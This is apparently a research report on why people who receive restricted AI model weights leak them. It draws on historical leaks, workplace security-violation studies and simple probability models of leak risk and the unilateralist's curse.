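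Caridi told investigators that he had been sending his screeners to a friend in Illinois, Russell Sprague, for five years. He believed that Sprague "was a film buff and only wished to view the films". Every awards season, Sprague sent him FedEx envelopes and shipping labels for the screeners. Sprague admitted making as many as six copies of each film for relatives and friends. He also said he had given copies to an unnamed third person in return for free use of a FedEx account.

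Caridi's documented motive was thus to do a friend a favour, which the prepaid envelopes made convenient. The evidence is his own statement, made after the FBI had traced the tapes, when he had good reason to appear naive. His account is still believable, because the Los Angeles Times mentions no payment to him and he had little to gain from his own marked copies appearing online.

Caridi does not fully meet the definition of a recipient leak, because he apparently never decided to make the films public. He was the first to disclose them, and someone further along the chain published them. The Mistral customer's employee would be in the same position if a friend uploaded Miqu without asking. Caridi's case also shows a weakness in marking copies, including fingerprinting model weights, because the threat of tracing deters only people who think their copy might become public.

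The Los Angeles Times' *Academy ousts actor involved in 'screener' flap* reported that the Academy's board voted unanimously to expel Caridi, and that Columbia Pictures and Warner Bros. sued both Caridi and Sprague. Sprague pleaded guilty to criminal copyright infringement involving more than 200 screeners, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2004).

Tracing closed this route after five years, but others remained. Disney had already sent some awards voters video cassettes instead of DVDs, for films including *25th Hour* and *Treasure Planet*. Neither film's screeners seem to have reached the internet. The copies Byers and colleagues found appeared to have leaked from DVD production or distribution, 27 and 37 days before the discs officially went on sale. Disney's precaution probably delayed the leaks but did not prevent them.

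### Doom 3 and a suspected hardware partner

The leak of an early version of the video game *Doom 3* could be the closest parallel to Miqu, if the usual story about it is true. Its developer, id Software, demonstrated the game at the E3 trade fair in May 2002. By early November, a 380 MB copy with three levels was circulating online. Many people blamed the graphics chip maker ATI, which could have needed an early copy to tune its products for the game.

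The attribution is weak. Neowin's *Who Leaked Doom III?* repeated a guess by another website, The Inquirer. In the forum thread *Doom III leaked* (2002), one user had "heard" that ATI was responsible and thought id might punish ATI by reducing support for its hardware. GamingBolt's *15 Unusual Ways Your Favorite Video Games Got Leaked* (2018) said that id's lead programmer, John Carmack, blamed ATI, but gave no quotation or source. It also described the demo as stolen, which might mean that no partner leaked it. ComputorEdge's *Is 'Doom III' leak really a scandal?* (2002) reported that id called the release unauthorized, but its columnist was suspicious because id had promoted earlier games with free demos.

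Nobody has publicly identified an individual leaker, so the motive is unknown. No public evidence shows that tracing worked or that id changed how it shared early copies. The case is better evidence of how an audience reacts to a leak. In *Doom 3 preview*, a discussion on a graphics programming forum, one fan called the leaker "the hero Jackass" and told id to choose its recipients more carefully. Another worried that the unfinished levels would spoil the surprise. Guru3D's *Doom III Alpha* used the leaked game to test graphics cards, much as developers later found uses for LLaMA unrelated to its leaker.

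### Tank manuals on the War Thunder forum

*War Thunder* is an online game in which players fight with detailed copies of real military vehicles. In July 2021, a user of its official forum thought that the developer, Gaijin Entertainment, had modelled Britain's Challenger 2 tank incorrectly. On 14 July the user, Fear_Naught, wrote, "All I try to do is point out the areas where they are incorrect," according to Kotaku Australia. Pages from a restricted manual for the tank appeared on the forum soon afterwards.

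This statement predates the leak, but it does not show whether the user cared more about an accurate tank or about being right. PC Gamer's *War Thunder fan leaks classified military documents to win an argument* gives the second explanation and describes a dispute about the gap between the turret and the hull. Fear_Naught had made the same point "a fair few times" and complained that pictures did not show the tank's complexity well. A manual would have been better proof. According to TechSpot's *A War Thunder player leaked classified documents*, the poster, whom it called Pyrophoric, claimed to be a former Challenger 2 commander and army instructor, so professional pride may also have been a motive.

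The leak did not change the game. Gaijin told PC Gamer that it used only unclassified sources and deleted classified ones as soon as possible (*War Thunder fan says tank is inaccurate, leaks classified military documents*). Britain's Ministry of Defence confirmed to Gaijin in writing that the manual was classified. Gaijin said it could not know who the user really was, and the account stayed open with an "outstanding community reputation".

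Three months later, someone who claimed to crew a French Leclerc tank posted part of its manual in a similar argument, according to Know Your Meme's *'War Thunder' Players Apparently Can't Stop Leaking Military Documents* (2021). A moderator responded that such posts endangered lives and would bring sanctions. The leaks continued, and Acer's *War Thunder's History of Classified Document Leaks* counts more than a dozen cases, including one from June 2022 involving Chinese tank ammunition. A computer maker's blog is not a strong source for the total. But the French leak alone shows that deleting the British manual and refusing to use it did not discourage everyone. Later posters may not have known about the earlier case, or may have cared more about the argument they were having.

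These posters used the documents as evidence and showed little interest in distributing them for their own sake. Their motive is therefore a poor guide to model leaks, where people want the files themselves.

### Jack Teixeira's Discord group

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard and had Top Secret clearance. From early 2022, he shared classified information on Discord, much of it about the war in Ukraine. He typed it out at first, then began posting photographs of documents around January 2023. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) says he reportedly took documents home to photograph because he feared that colleagues would catch him transcribing them at work.

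In March 2023, he told the group that he had been "very happy and willing and enthusiastic" to share something that few people got to see. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023) quotes this message and says he also encouraged other users to request particular information. Few leakers have stated their enthusiasm so plainly before being arrested.

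The evidence of status-seeking is at least as strong. In a November 2022 message quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), Teixeira described his job as "foreign intel", though he worked in technical support. He added that "[k]nowing what happens more than pretty much anyone else is cool". Members of his chat group also said bravado motivated him more than ideology, according to WBUR (2023). After Teixeira's sentencing, Attorney General Merrick Garland said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* that he had tried "to impress anonymous friends on the internet", and the head of the FBI's Boston office also blamed his ego.

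Prosecutors chose which messages to quote and wanted the judge to keep Teixeira in custody, and the rules of evidence for trials did not apply at that stage. But he wrote the messages before he knew they would matter in court. GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024) reported that his lawyers said his autism had contributed to his behaviour and that he was more like an adolescent who meant no harm. That description is compatible with a wish to impress friends.

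The inspector general left the question of motive to the Justice Department and the FBI, but the report does describe how Teixeira behaved at work. At an intelligence briefing in October 2022, he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer some himself, apparently using secret information that he had no reason to know. He seems to have enjoyed displaying his knowledge even in front of people who could punish him.

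The report also explains why the leaks continued. Teixeira's unit had encouraged technical staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. During quiet night shifts, people could print classified documents unmonitored. Colleagues noticed Teixeira's searches or note-taking several times, but three people in his supervisory chain deliberately did not tell security officials everything they knew. The inspector general thought that telling them everything could have ended the leaks several months earlier.

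Teixeira appears to have distinguished between sharing with his group and publishing to the world. When another user suggested a blog, he replied that this "would be the equivalent of what chelsea manning did", according to the Portland Press Herald. Manning had leaked US military files in 2010. The defence argued that prosecutors had no evidence he intended the information to spread widely. JURIST's *US prosecutors argue airman suspected of leaking classified documents should remain in* (2023) reported that prosecutors answered that he had posted on several Discord servers, one with as many as 150 users. He could hardly have expected so many people to keep a secret, but they still knew him by his username.

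In the same March message, Teixeira said he had decided to stop. The FBI arrested him the following month, by which time the documents had spread to other sites and eventually to pro-Russian military bloggers. Someone had smashed a tablet, a laptop and a games console found in a dumpster at his home, but investigators had records from the platform and of his searches on government computers. He pleaded guilty to six counts and received 15 years in prison. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*, the judge told him it was "truly unfortunate" that others had not done more to stop him.

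Even Teixeira's private messages are not enough to separate enthusiasm from a desire for status. He said he enjoyed giving people access, and part of the appeal was that almost nobody else could. The evidence on miqudev is far thinner, so it is unlikely to separate the two motives either.

### How far the comparison holds for model weights

| Leaked material | Size | What people needed to use it | Known penalties | Was public release coming anyway? |
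|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Usually one or more files of 700 MB | A video player | Expulsion and lawsuits for Caridi, a felony conviction for Sprague, six months' home confinement for Gonzalez | Yes, usually within months |
| *Doom 3* | 380 MB | A recent graphics card | None known | Yes, in 2004 |
| Tank manuals | A few pages | Nothing special | None known | No |
| Teixeira's documents | Hundreds of pages | Nothing special | 15 years in prison | No |
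| LLaMA | 235 GB for all four models | A powerful computer at first, later a good laptop for the smaller versions | None known for the leaker | Not to the general public |
| Miqu | 25.5 to 48.8 GB per version | One or more powerful graphics cards, or a computer with a lot of memory | None known | No |

Weights are much larger than leaked films, games and documents, but faster connections have made up for this, so file size is no reason to dismiss the comparison with films. Byers and colleagues needed about a week to collect 18 GB of film samples through a cable modem. At that pace, a 700 MB film would have taken six and a half hours. Miqu's 41.4 GB version takes about 55 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second.

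A more important difference is what people can do with the files. A film buff can enjoy a tape even if no one else has a copy. A model enthusiast can also use a private copy, but gains more when strangers have the weights too, because they may write better software for the model or fine-tune new versions. This gives the enthusiast a reason to publish the weights, and Caridi had no similar reason to publish films. The film and military cases may therefore understate how often people leak models because they want the public to have them.

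An expected release does not explain the leaks in the table, because they happened both with and without one. Insiders leaked films that anyone could soon buy, and soldiers or people claiming to be soldiers leaked manuals that no government intended to publish.

The comparison is most informative about penalties. Teixeira had signed agreements acknowledging that disclosure could be a crime, and each count under the Espionage Act carried up to ten years in prison. If he took that risk to impress a chat group, an AI company employee could plausibly risk a job and a lawsuit for the same reason. Penalties may still have deterred other people, since a decision not to leak leaves no record.

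Leakers who seek status are also easier to identify, because they need an audience, and its members can become witnesses, as Teixeira's friends did. An enthusiast who uploads files from a new account and never mentions them again leaves much less evidence. Status-seekers are therefore probably overrepresented among leakers whose motives are known, so their prominence in these cases is only weak evidence that the anonymous people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu also wanted status.

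## Surveys and experiments on breaking security rules without malice

Court records and private messages reveal the motives of a few leakers whom investigators caught. Researchers have also surveyed hundreds of office workers who were not caught, to learn why employees break security rules when they mean no harm. Employees are more willing to break a rule if doing so would help them work, if their colleagues would do the same and if they have an excuse ready. The threat of punishment seems to make less difference. These findings help explain why a recipient might copy weights to a more convenient place, but much less of the research applies to posting them in public.

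### Job performance, colleagues and self-image

A non-malicious violation is a deliberate breach of a security rule by someone who does not intend to harm the organization. Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Nonmalicious Security Violations in the Workplace*, proposed a model of why people commit such violations and tested it with a survey of computer users at work. Four expectations predicted whether respondents intended to break a rule:

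- **Relative advantage:** breaking the rule would help them do their job.
- **Perceived security risk:** the act could expose the organization to harm, which made people less willing.
- **Workgroup norms:** their immediate colleagues would find the act acceptable.
- **Perceived identity match:** the act suited their idea of the kind of person they were.

Respondents' attitudes towards the security policy and the punishment they expected had no significant influence. An employee can therefore think a policy is sensible and still break it when busy. In an earlier thesis on the same subject, Guo (2010) identified expected job performance and workgroup norms as the key determinants, and found that intentions depended partly on context.

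Relative advantage roughly corresponds to the convenience a recipient of weights would gain by breaking a rule. Identity match is closest to enthusiasm, since someone who identifies with the open-model community may feel that sharing a model is in character. Workgroup norms are harder to apply because the survey asked about colleagues, whereas the people who applauded the Miqu leak were mostly strangers on Hugging Face. If the leaker's colleagues would have disapproved and an online group would have cheered, the survey's model does not show which group would have mattered more.

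A survey of 185 employees, *Understanding the violation of IS security policy in organizations*, also found that respondents' intentions to break security policy depended on what people important to them expected and on how their co-workers behaved. Their bonds with the organization had mixed effects, so a developer cannot assume that a customer's loyal staff will be careful. An employee may even break a supplier's rule out of loyalty, because the rule slows down the employer's project.

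### Excuses that make a breach acceptable

Most people who break a rule do not reject it outright. The criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued in 1957 that offenders use excuses to set a rule aside for the occasion and avoid feeling guilty, which they called neutralization. Siponen and Vance applied the idea to information security in *Neutralization* (2010), asking people how much they agreed with statements that excused a breach and how likely they were to act as an employee in a short story did.

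In one story, a manager called Pekka wants to analyse his company's customer database while travelling. The database contains credit card numbers, and company policy forbids copying it to an unencrypted USB drive. Pekka knows that a colleague recently got in trouble for doing this, but he expects to save the company time and money, so he copies the database.

The table lists the survey's six excuses, with the correlation between accepting each one and intending to act like the character. The last column gives invented examples of how a recipient might adapt each excuse to model weights.

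| Excuse | What respondents agreed with | Correlation with intention | Possible version for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to higher loyalties | Breaking the policy is all right if it gets a job done | 0.66 | Researchers need this model for their work |
| Defence of necessity | It is all right in a hurry, under a deadline or with little other choice | 0.57 | The approved route would take days |
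| Metaphor of the ledger | Hard work and usual obedience make up for an occasional breach | 0.55 | I have done a lot to improve this model |
| Denial of injury | It is all right if it causes no harm | 0.53 | Everyone will have the model next week anyway |
| Condemnation of the condemners | It is less wrong if the policy is unreasonable, slow or too restrictive | 0.45 | A company that praises openness should not restrict its model |
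| Denial of responsibility | It is all right if the policy is unclear or nobody advertised it | 0.34 | Nobody showed me the terms |

A correlation of 1 means that the two answers rose together perfectly, and 0 means that they had no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of variation that the two answers share, which is about 44% for higher loyalties. For formal sanctions, such as a reprimand, the correlation was −0.28, so the shared variation was about 8%. The correlations for losing other people's respect (−0.30) and for shame (−0.26) were similar.

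The label "higher loyalties" is misleading here because it suggests a cause greater than the company, whereas respondents rated statements about finishing their work. The strongest correlation in the table is therefore evidence that people excuse a breach for the sake of their job. It provides little evidence about someone who leaks a model because they believe the public ought to have it.

The table also cannot show which excuses work. People who accepted one tended to accept the rest, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.77 for every pair, so all six answers may reflect the same relaxed attitude to security policy.

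The excuses also resemble the behaviour they are supposed to explain. A respondent who agrees that it is all right to break policy to get a job done has nearly said that they would do what Pekka did. Siponen and Vance checked whether people's general habits in answering the questionnaire had inflated the results, and attributed only about 1% of the variation in answers to this. This makes careless or uniform answering an unlikely explanation, but it cannot show that the excuse came before the intention. *The Effect of Neutralization* (Hsu, Cheng and Chang-Chien, 2023) points out that people can make excuses both before and after a violation, and that past studies have concentrated on excuses made beforehand.

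Whether an excuse came before or after the act matters for the leaks of 2023 and 2024. Several users in the Hugging Face threads about Miqu gave reasons why the leak was acceptable, but only after the files were public. Even an earlier excuse would explain only why the leaker felt free to act. Someone who sincerely believes that publishing a model would hurt nobody still needs a reason to do it.

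### Excuses compared with the threat of punishment

Deterrence theory assumes that people weigh the likely punishment against what they stand to gain. Researchers usually ask how certain and how severe a person expects the punishment to be. Siponen and Vance multiplied the two ratings:

expected sanction = certainty (0 to 10) × severity (0 to 10)

The average scores for the three measures of formal sanctions ranged from about 30 to 48 out of 100. Each score is a rating of the penalty's severity multiplied by a rating of its likelihood, so a severe penalty scores low if the person does not expect anyone to impose it. For example, a recipient who rates the consequences of leaking weights at 10 but the chance of suffering them at 1 scores 10. An office worker who rates the trouble caused by a reprimand at 4 and its likelihood at 6 scores 24.

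*The Nexus Between Sanctions and Neutralization in Information Security* (2025), the newest study to compare excuses with sanctions, surveyed 246 employees in the United Kingdom about using removable devices and opening unsafe links. Sanctions had less influence on people who accepted excuses, but strict sanctions could offset the influence of the excuses. This supports a tougher approach than most of the earlier results do. But the study did not impose stricter sanctions on one group of employees, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment would be that tougher rules change behaviour.

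The broadest test of the competing explanations comes from a single company. Vance, Siponen and Straub (2020), in *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations*, collected answers from 615 employees of a multinational in 48 countries. Each respondent read one of six scenarios, picked at random, about a breach that the company's own security manager considered a problem. The researchers then estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant:

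| Factor | Standardized effect on intention to break the policy | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the act is morally wrong | −0.47 | Yes |
| Acceptance of excuses | 0.20 | Yes |
| Shame | −0.12 | Yes |
| Informal sanctions, such as losing colleagues' respect | 0.07 | No |
| Formal sanctions | 0.01 | No |

An effect of −0.47 means that moral disapproval one standard deviation higher went with an intention to break the policy about half a standard deviation lower. Moral belief had more than twice the effect of excuses, a comparison the researchers' 2010 study had not made. Adding excuses to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained to 22.3%, and adding moral beliefs raised it to 36.3%. Fear of losing other people's respect did matter among people who valued a group's interests above their own.

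The survey also included a small experiment. In some versions of the scenario, assigned at random, the character recognized that the act broke company policy. This made no significant difference to what respondents said they would do, perhaps because they had already realized that the act was forbidden or because knowing it did not matter much to them. The result gives little support to the idea that people would have kept a model private if they had been reminded of the terms.

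Reviews of the wider literature find somewhat more support for deterrence. Trang and Brendel (2019) statistically combined earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found that sanctions have an overall effect on rule-breaking, though the effect depended on the setting and was stronger for malicious acts. Another meta-analysis from the same year, by Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, covered many possible influences on compliance. According to Vance and colleagues, it found that measures of deterrence had some of the weakest effects and moral beliefs one of the strongest.

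These results do not show that a company could abolish its penalties without consequence. All 615 employees in the multinational worked under broadly the same rules, so the survey compared their impressions of those rules rather than comparing a strict company with a lenient one. The threat of dismissal might have kept all of them from doing something worse, and the survey would not have detected it. Some people may also regard an act as wrong partly because their employer punishes it, in which case part of the effect of punishment would be counted as an effect of moral belief.

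Siponen (2025) warns in *Toward a Theory of Passive Sanctions in Cybersecurity* that the monitoring needed to enforce sanctions can have side effects. A developer whose weights are on a customer's computers usually cannot do this monitoring itself.

### The compliance budget

Excuses and penalties concern a single decision to break a rule, but employees deal with many security rules every day. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organizations about why they did or did not follow security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on the personal drawbacks and benefits of complying.

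Beautement and colleagues compared employees' willingness to comply to a budget. Each demand uses up some of it, and they expect compliance to fall beyond a certain point. Suppose an engineer will put up with 30 minutes of security procedures a week, and passwords, approvals and training already take 20. The company then adds a 15-minute procedure for moving a model to a test machine. The procedure looks modest on its own, but it brings the total to 35 minutes, and the engineer starts looking for a way round either the new procedure or an older one.

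The numbers are only an illustration, because interviews cannot measure such a budget and it would not be fixed. An organization can influence how much effort its staff will tolerate, and it can drop less useful rules so that staff have more patience for the important ones. At a company that holds a supplier's weights, a tedious policy on expense claims or ordinary documents could therefore indirectly make the weights less safe.

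A larger set of interviews is consistent with this account. In *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) analysed the reasons 126 employees gave for not complying, and identified a perceived conflict between security and productive work. They argued that simply forbidding behaviour and punishing offenders does not suit workplaces where employees collaborate, share and show initiative. Research groups are workplaces of this kind.

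However, interviewees have some reason to present themselves favourably. Saying that security stopped them from doing their jobs sounds more respectable than admitting to laziness or curiosity, and it shifts some of the blame to the employer. The interviews are therefore better evidence that awkward rules cause workarounds than of how often people break rules for reasons they would rather not mention.

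None of these studies focused on machine-learning teams, who could be more or less likely than other office workers to break security rules. Engineers know more ways to move a large file, and many are used to downloading models freely from public websites, which could make a restricted model seem like an exception. But they also understand better than most people that nobody can recall a published file.

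### Why people contribute to open-source software

Workplace surveys cover why people ignore rules, but not why they would give something to strangers. Research on open-source developers, who let anyone use and change their code, comes closer to answering the second question. *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (Lakhani and Wolf, 2005) surveyed 684 developers from 287 projects and found that the strongest influence on how much effort they put in was enjoyment, particularly how creative they felt while working on the project.

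Asked to choose up to three reasons for contributing, about 45% of the developers said the code was intellectually stimulating to write, and about a third said source code should be open. Only about 11% chose a better reputation in the open-source community. Developers may have been reluctant to admit to wanting a reputation, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

The balance may have shifted since then toward social reasons and reputation. *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (Gerosa et al., 2021) repeated much of the earlier research with 242 open-source contributors and found both motives more common than before, although learning and intellectual stimulation were still important. Open-source work had become a route to a career by then, so a good reputation was worth more.

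This evidence fits the people who improved the leaked models better than the people who leaked them. Shrinking LLaMA to run on a laptop or merging Miqu with another model is a technical puzzle that someone can enjoy for its own sake. Uploading finished files is mostly waiting, so the first person to leak a model would get little of the creative pleasure that Lakhani and Wolf measured. The remaining motives would be a belief in openness, the hope of recognition and the pleasure of seeing what other people do with the model.

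Open-source contributors also give away work, but they have a right to share it, and most can do so under a name they use elsewhere. Leakers have to hide because the work belongs to somebody else. They can still enjoy praise for a pseudonym, but they lose much of the career value of a reputation. Hiding does not weaken ideology as a motive in the same way, because a person who believes that models should be open achieves that aim even if nobody learns their name. Ideology should therefore be a more common motive among leakers than among ordinary contributors, though this is only a guess because no survey has asked leakers.

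### Predictions for model weights

If the workplace findings apply to weights, they imply several things that a developer or researcher could check.

**An expected release should make a leak easier to excuse.** A recipient who thinks a model will be public next week can tell themselves that leaking it today harms nobody. Stable Diffusion and Llama 3.1 both leaked shortly before their releases, which is consistent with this. But an approaching release also leaves less to gain from a leak. These opposing effects may explain why expected releases did not distinguish the models that leaked from those that did not.

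The survey results imply that recipients would find it easier to excuse breaking a rule that the developer appears to take lightly. Meta described LLaMA as a public release but approved applicants case by case, which gave recipients an argument that the restriction was unreasonable. Mensch's remark that Mistral had distributed its model "quite openly" suggests that mixed messages may also have affected how seriously the customer's staff took the terms.

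**Slow approval is likely to lead to unapproved copies.** If a customer's engineers have to wait a week for permission to use a model on a second machine, some will copy it themselves. A company could test this by counting unapproved copies before and after it speeds up approval. The compliance budget predicts that the number will fall, even if nobody ever publishes the model.

**Beliefs about openness probably matter more than fear of dismissal.** Moral belief had the strongest effect in the multinational survey. Two employees with the same contract and facing the same penalty could disagree about whether leaking a model or withholding it is the betrayal. A developer would find this difficult to act on, because many of the researchers with the best reasons to study a model also believe in open science, and most of them keep to the terms of what they receive.

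**Colleagues' habits probably matter more than the written policy.** A team that routinely passes models around on portable drives will have more stray copies than one that doesn't, even if both have signed the same agreement. But people who tolerate a copy on a colleague's laptop may well be horrified if someone posts a torrent of the model on 4chan.

### From private copies to public posting

Most of these findings concern what people say they would do. Vance and colleagues defend the method on the grounds that intention correlates strongly with behaviour, and they saw no reason why security should be an exception. People also find it easier to admit to an intention in an imaginary situation than to a real offence. But evidence on security training shows how far what people say can differ from what they do. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies and found that training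 improved predictors of behaviour, such as knowledge and attitudes, by 1.02 standard deviations. The estimate for behaviour itself was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be zero.

A second problem is that the scenarios deliberately describe common acts. Respondents cannot give realistic answers about situations they would never meet, so Siponen and Vance first asked 111 security specialists and managers in Finland which violations were most common and significant. Of the 54 who replied, 24 mentioned unlocked workstations, 14 copying sensitive data to insecure USB devices, and 13 revealing confidential information to outsiders. The researchers then wrote scenarios about workstations, USB drives and shared passwords, but none about revealing information to outsiders, the listed violation most like a recipient leak.

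Results for one kind of violation may not apply to another. In the multinational survey, the average intention to break the policy ranged from 1.31 for using portable media from an unknown source to 2.99 for reading confidential documents. Intentions varied this much between routine breaches at one company, so we shouldn't assume that an estimate for USB drives applies to publishing a supplier's most valuable files. *Managing Risks in Everyday Cybersecurity* (Prabhu, 2025) distinguishes active risks, such as using USB devices, from passive ones, such as failing to secure a portable device. Publishing weights is an active risk, and the upload usually takes hours, during which the leaker could change their mind.

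*High-risk deviant decisions* observes that the sanctions in this research are typically moderate and would not end anyone's career, but an employee who leaks a supplier's model could lose their job and face a lawsuit. Fear of punishment may therefore prevent many more leaks of weights than the weak effects of reprimands in these studies suggest.

The most important difference is who benefits. In all three of Siponen and Vance's stories, the character expects the breach to save the company time. This makes it easy to say the breach was needed to get the job done, which was the excuse most closely related to intention. Publishing weights does nothing for the leaker's employer and may lose it a supplier. Someone who posts a model on a public forum cannot plausibly use the same excuse and would need a different one, such as the public's interest in open models. The workplace surveys hardly tested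 excuses of that kind.

Harm is also harder to deny once a copy is public. Pekka can delete the database from his USB drive when he gets home, and he will often be right that no harm came of it. Someone who publishes weights and says it is harmless is predicting what every future user will do with them, and cannot take the files back if the prediction is wrong. That takes far more optimism than Pekka needs, though a leaker may still believe it, especially about an old model.

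It is therefore more useful to treat a leak as two decisions, first to copy the weights and then to make them public. Copying weights from an approved server to a laptop or a personal account is an ordinary workplace violation, and relative advantage, excuses and the compliance budget probably explain it fairly well. Someone who makes the copy public must also want other people to have it or to know who supplied it, and convenience doesn't explain either motive. Impatience explains how Presser obtained LLaMA, but he then spent part of the night helping strangers download it.

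Different people can make the two decisions, as happened with Caridi's screeners. An engineer might take a model home to avoid a slow remote connection, and a friend who got a copy might post it out of enthusiasm or for credit.

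## Models of why more recipients make a leak likelier

Most recipients may be very unlikely to copy a model, and even less likely to publish the copy. But one published copy is enough for a leak, so a developer's risk depends on both how many people have the files and how trustworthy each of them is. A few simple mathematical models show how quickly the risk grows with the number of recipients, and why one leak is poor evidence about the others.

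### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose n people hold a model's weights, and each has the same probability p of leaking them during some period, such as the months before a planned release. Each person keeps the weights private with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them do so is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, so:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

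If p is 0.1%, the chance of a leak is about 1% for 10 recipients, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. It passes 50% at 693 recipients. Cutting the number of recipients from 1,000 to 500 would reduce the chance to 39%, and so would vetting applicants well enough to halve p. The 0.1% is an example, not an estimate of how often recipients leak.

The value of n should be the number of people who can copy the files, not the number of organizations the developer has approved. If 40 customers each have 25 employees who can copy the files, and the chance of a leak is set at 0.1% per recipient, counting customers gives a 4% chance of at least one leak, while counting employees gives 63%. The count should exclude employees who can only send requests to the model, but include a contractor who maintains the storage.

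The formula also assumes that recipients decide independently, which is unlikely among people who share a manager or an online community. Suppose recipients' shared norms are equally likely to be strict, so that nobody leaks, or relaxed, so that each person leaks with probability 0.2%. Each person's average probability of leaking is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak among 1,000 people falls from 63% to 43%. Under relaxed norms it is 86%, and several people may leak the same model. Supervision also links people's decisions, because everyone on a team becomes more likely to leak when a manager stops checking who copies files.

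Other people can also change p itself. In an experiment described by Boston College, 73% of people deciding with a partner tried to cheat in a raffle, compared with 54% of those deciding alone. In experiments on antisocial messages, Reuben, a researcher at New York University Abu Dhabi, found that a "partner in crime" reduced guilt only by taking an active part in the decision. A friend who urges a recipient to publish might therefore raise p more than a colleague who merely has the same files, although none of these experiments involved a breach as serious as leaking a model.

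### How long the first leak takes

To add time to the model, let r be the rate at which each recipient leaks. If r is 0.1% a year, about one recipient in a thousand would leak in a year. The rates of independent people add up, so n people have a combined rate of nr, and:

chance of a leak by time t = 1 − e^(−nrt)

expected wait for the first leak = 1 ÷ (nr)

Here e is the constant 2.718. At 0.1% a year, the expected wait is 100 years for 10 people and one year for 1,000.

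LLaMA leaked after about a week, which suggests a combined rate of one leak a week. That rate is the number of recipients (n) multiplied by the rate at which each one leaks (r), and it doesn't determine either value separately. A hundred recipients each leaking at a rate of 1% a week would produce the same average wait as 10,000 at 0.01%, so the speed of the leak cannot show that Meta's recipients were careless.

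Even the product is very uncertain after a single leak. If that leak came after one week, the 95% confidence interval for the average wait runs from two days to nine months.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a similar model to study how long large groups can keep a secret. Grimes took three scandals that insiders had exposed, estimated how many people knew about each, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each was exposed. PRISM, a US National Security Agency surveillance programme, stayed secret for six years with an estimated 30,000 people knowing about it, which gave a minimum of about 4 leaks per million people a year. A scandal over FBI forensic tests stayed secret for six years with an estimated 500 people knowing, which gave a minimum of 245 per million.

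Grimes deliberately used the agency's entire staff of 30,000 to keep his estimate low. If only 300 of them knew about the programme, the rate would be a hundred times higher. His estimates, like any based on LLaMA, depend on a headcount that nobody outside the organization knows.

At the FBI rate, a group of 1,000 would take about four years on average to leak a model, and the chance of a leak within two weeks would be about 1%. Stable Diffusion went to about 1,000 researchers and leaked within two weeks. People may well leak a model more readily than a secret that could ruin them. But Grimes's rates are minimum estimates from cases outside AI, and Stable Diffusion attracts attention partly because it leaked.

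The number of recipients also changes as a developer approves more applications. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) amended his formula to add up the risk over time as a group grows or shrinks. If the number of people with LLaMA had risen steadily from zero to 1,000 during the first week, the total exposure would have been the same as if 500 people had held it all week. The estimated leak rate per person would then be twice as high as if all 1,000 had received it on the first day.

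### The unilateralist's curse

Some recipients may believe that publishing a model would benefit everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that well-meaning people can still release too often if any one of them can act alone. The person who most overestimates the benefit decides for the whole group, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse.

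Bostrom and colleagues give as one example the American magazine *The Progressive*, whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Probably only four governments knew the mechanism, Bostrom and colleagues write, and all four had decided to keep it secret.

In their model, each person estimates the value of an action to the public and acts if the estimate is above zero. The estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose a release has a true value of −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One person releases the model only if their error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 16%. For five people, the chance that at least one does so is:

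1 − (1 − 0.159)⁵ ≈ 58%

No one in this example is biased. The average estimate is still −1, but the highest of the five estimates averages about +0.16, which is enough for the person who made it to go ahead.

The leak-probability formula applies here too, with p as the chance that one person makes a large enough error. A p of 0.1% corresponds to a release with a true value of about −3.1. If 1,000 people have the files, there is still a 63% chance that someone releases them, even though almost all of them correctly consider the release harmful. The model shows how well-meaning people could cause a leak, but not that they did, since outsiders could not distinguish such a leak from one by a single recipient who wanted applause.

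Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position hold back enough to cancel the bias. They suggest three ways to do this.

The most direct remedy is to share information and reasons before anyone acts. But recipients of a model often don't know who else has it, and people can still disagree after a full discussion.

A recipient who cannot consult the others can require a higher estimated benefit before releasing the model. Their decision matters only if everyone else has decided against release, which would suggest that they are too optimistic. If true values vary around zero as much as people's errors do, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. In the example with a true value of −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of four people releases the model from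 50% to 9%.

The remaining option is to keep one's own opinion but let someone else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules. If the five people in the example took a majority vote, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 58% to 3%. Even letting only the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias, and so would a licence that reserves the decision for the developer. But commercial interests may distort the developer's judgment, and recipients who obey the licence cannot correct that.

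### Whistle-blowers and rational recipients

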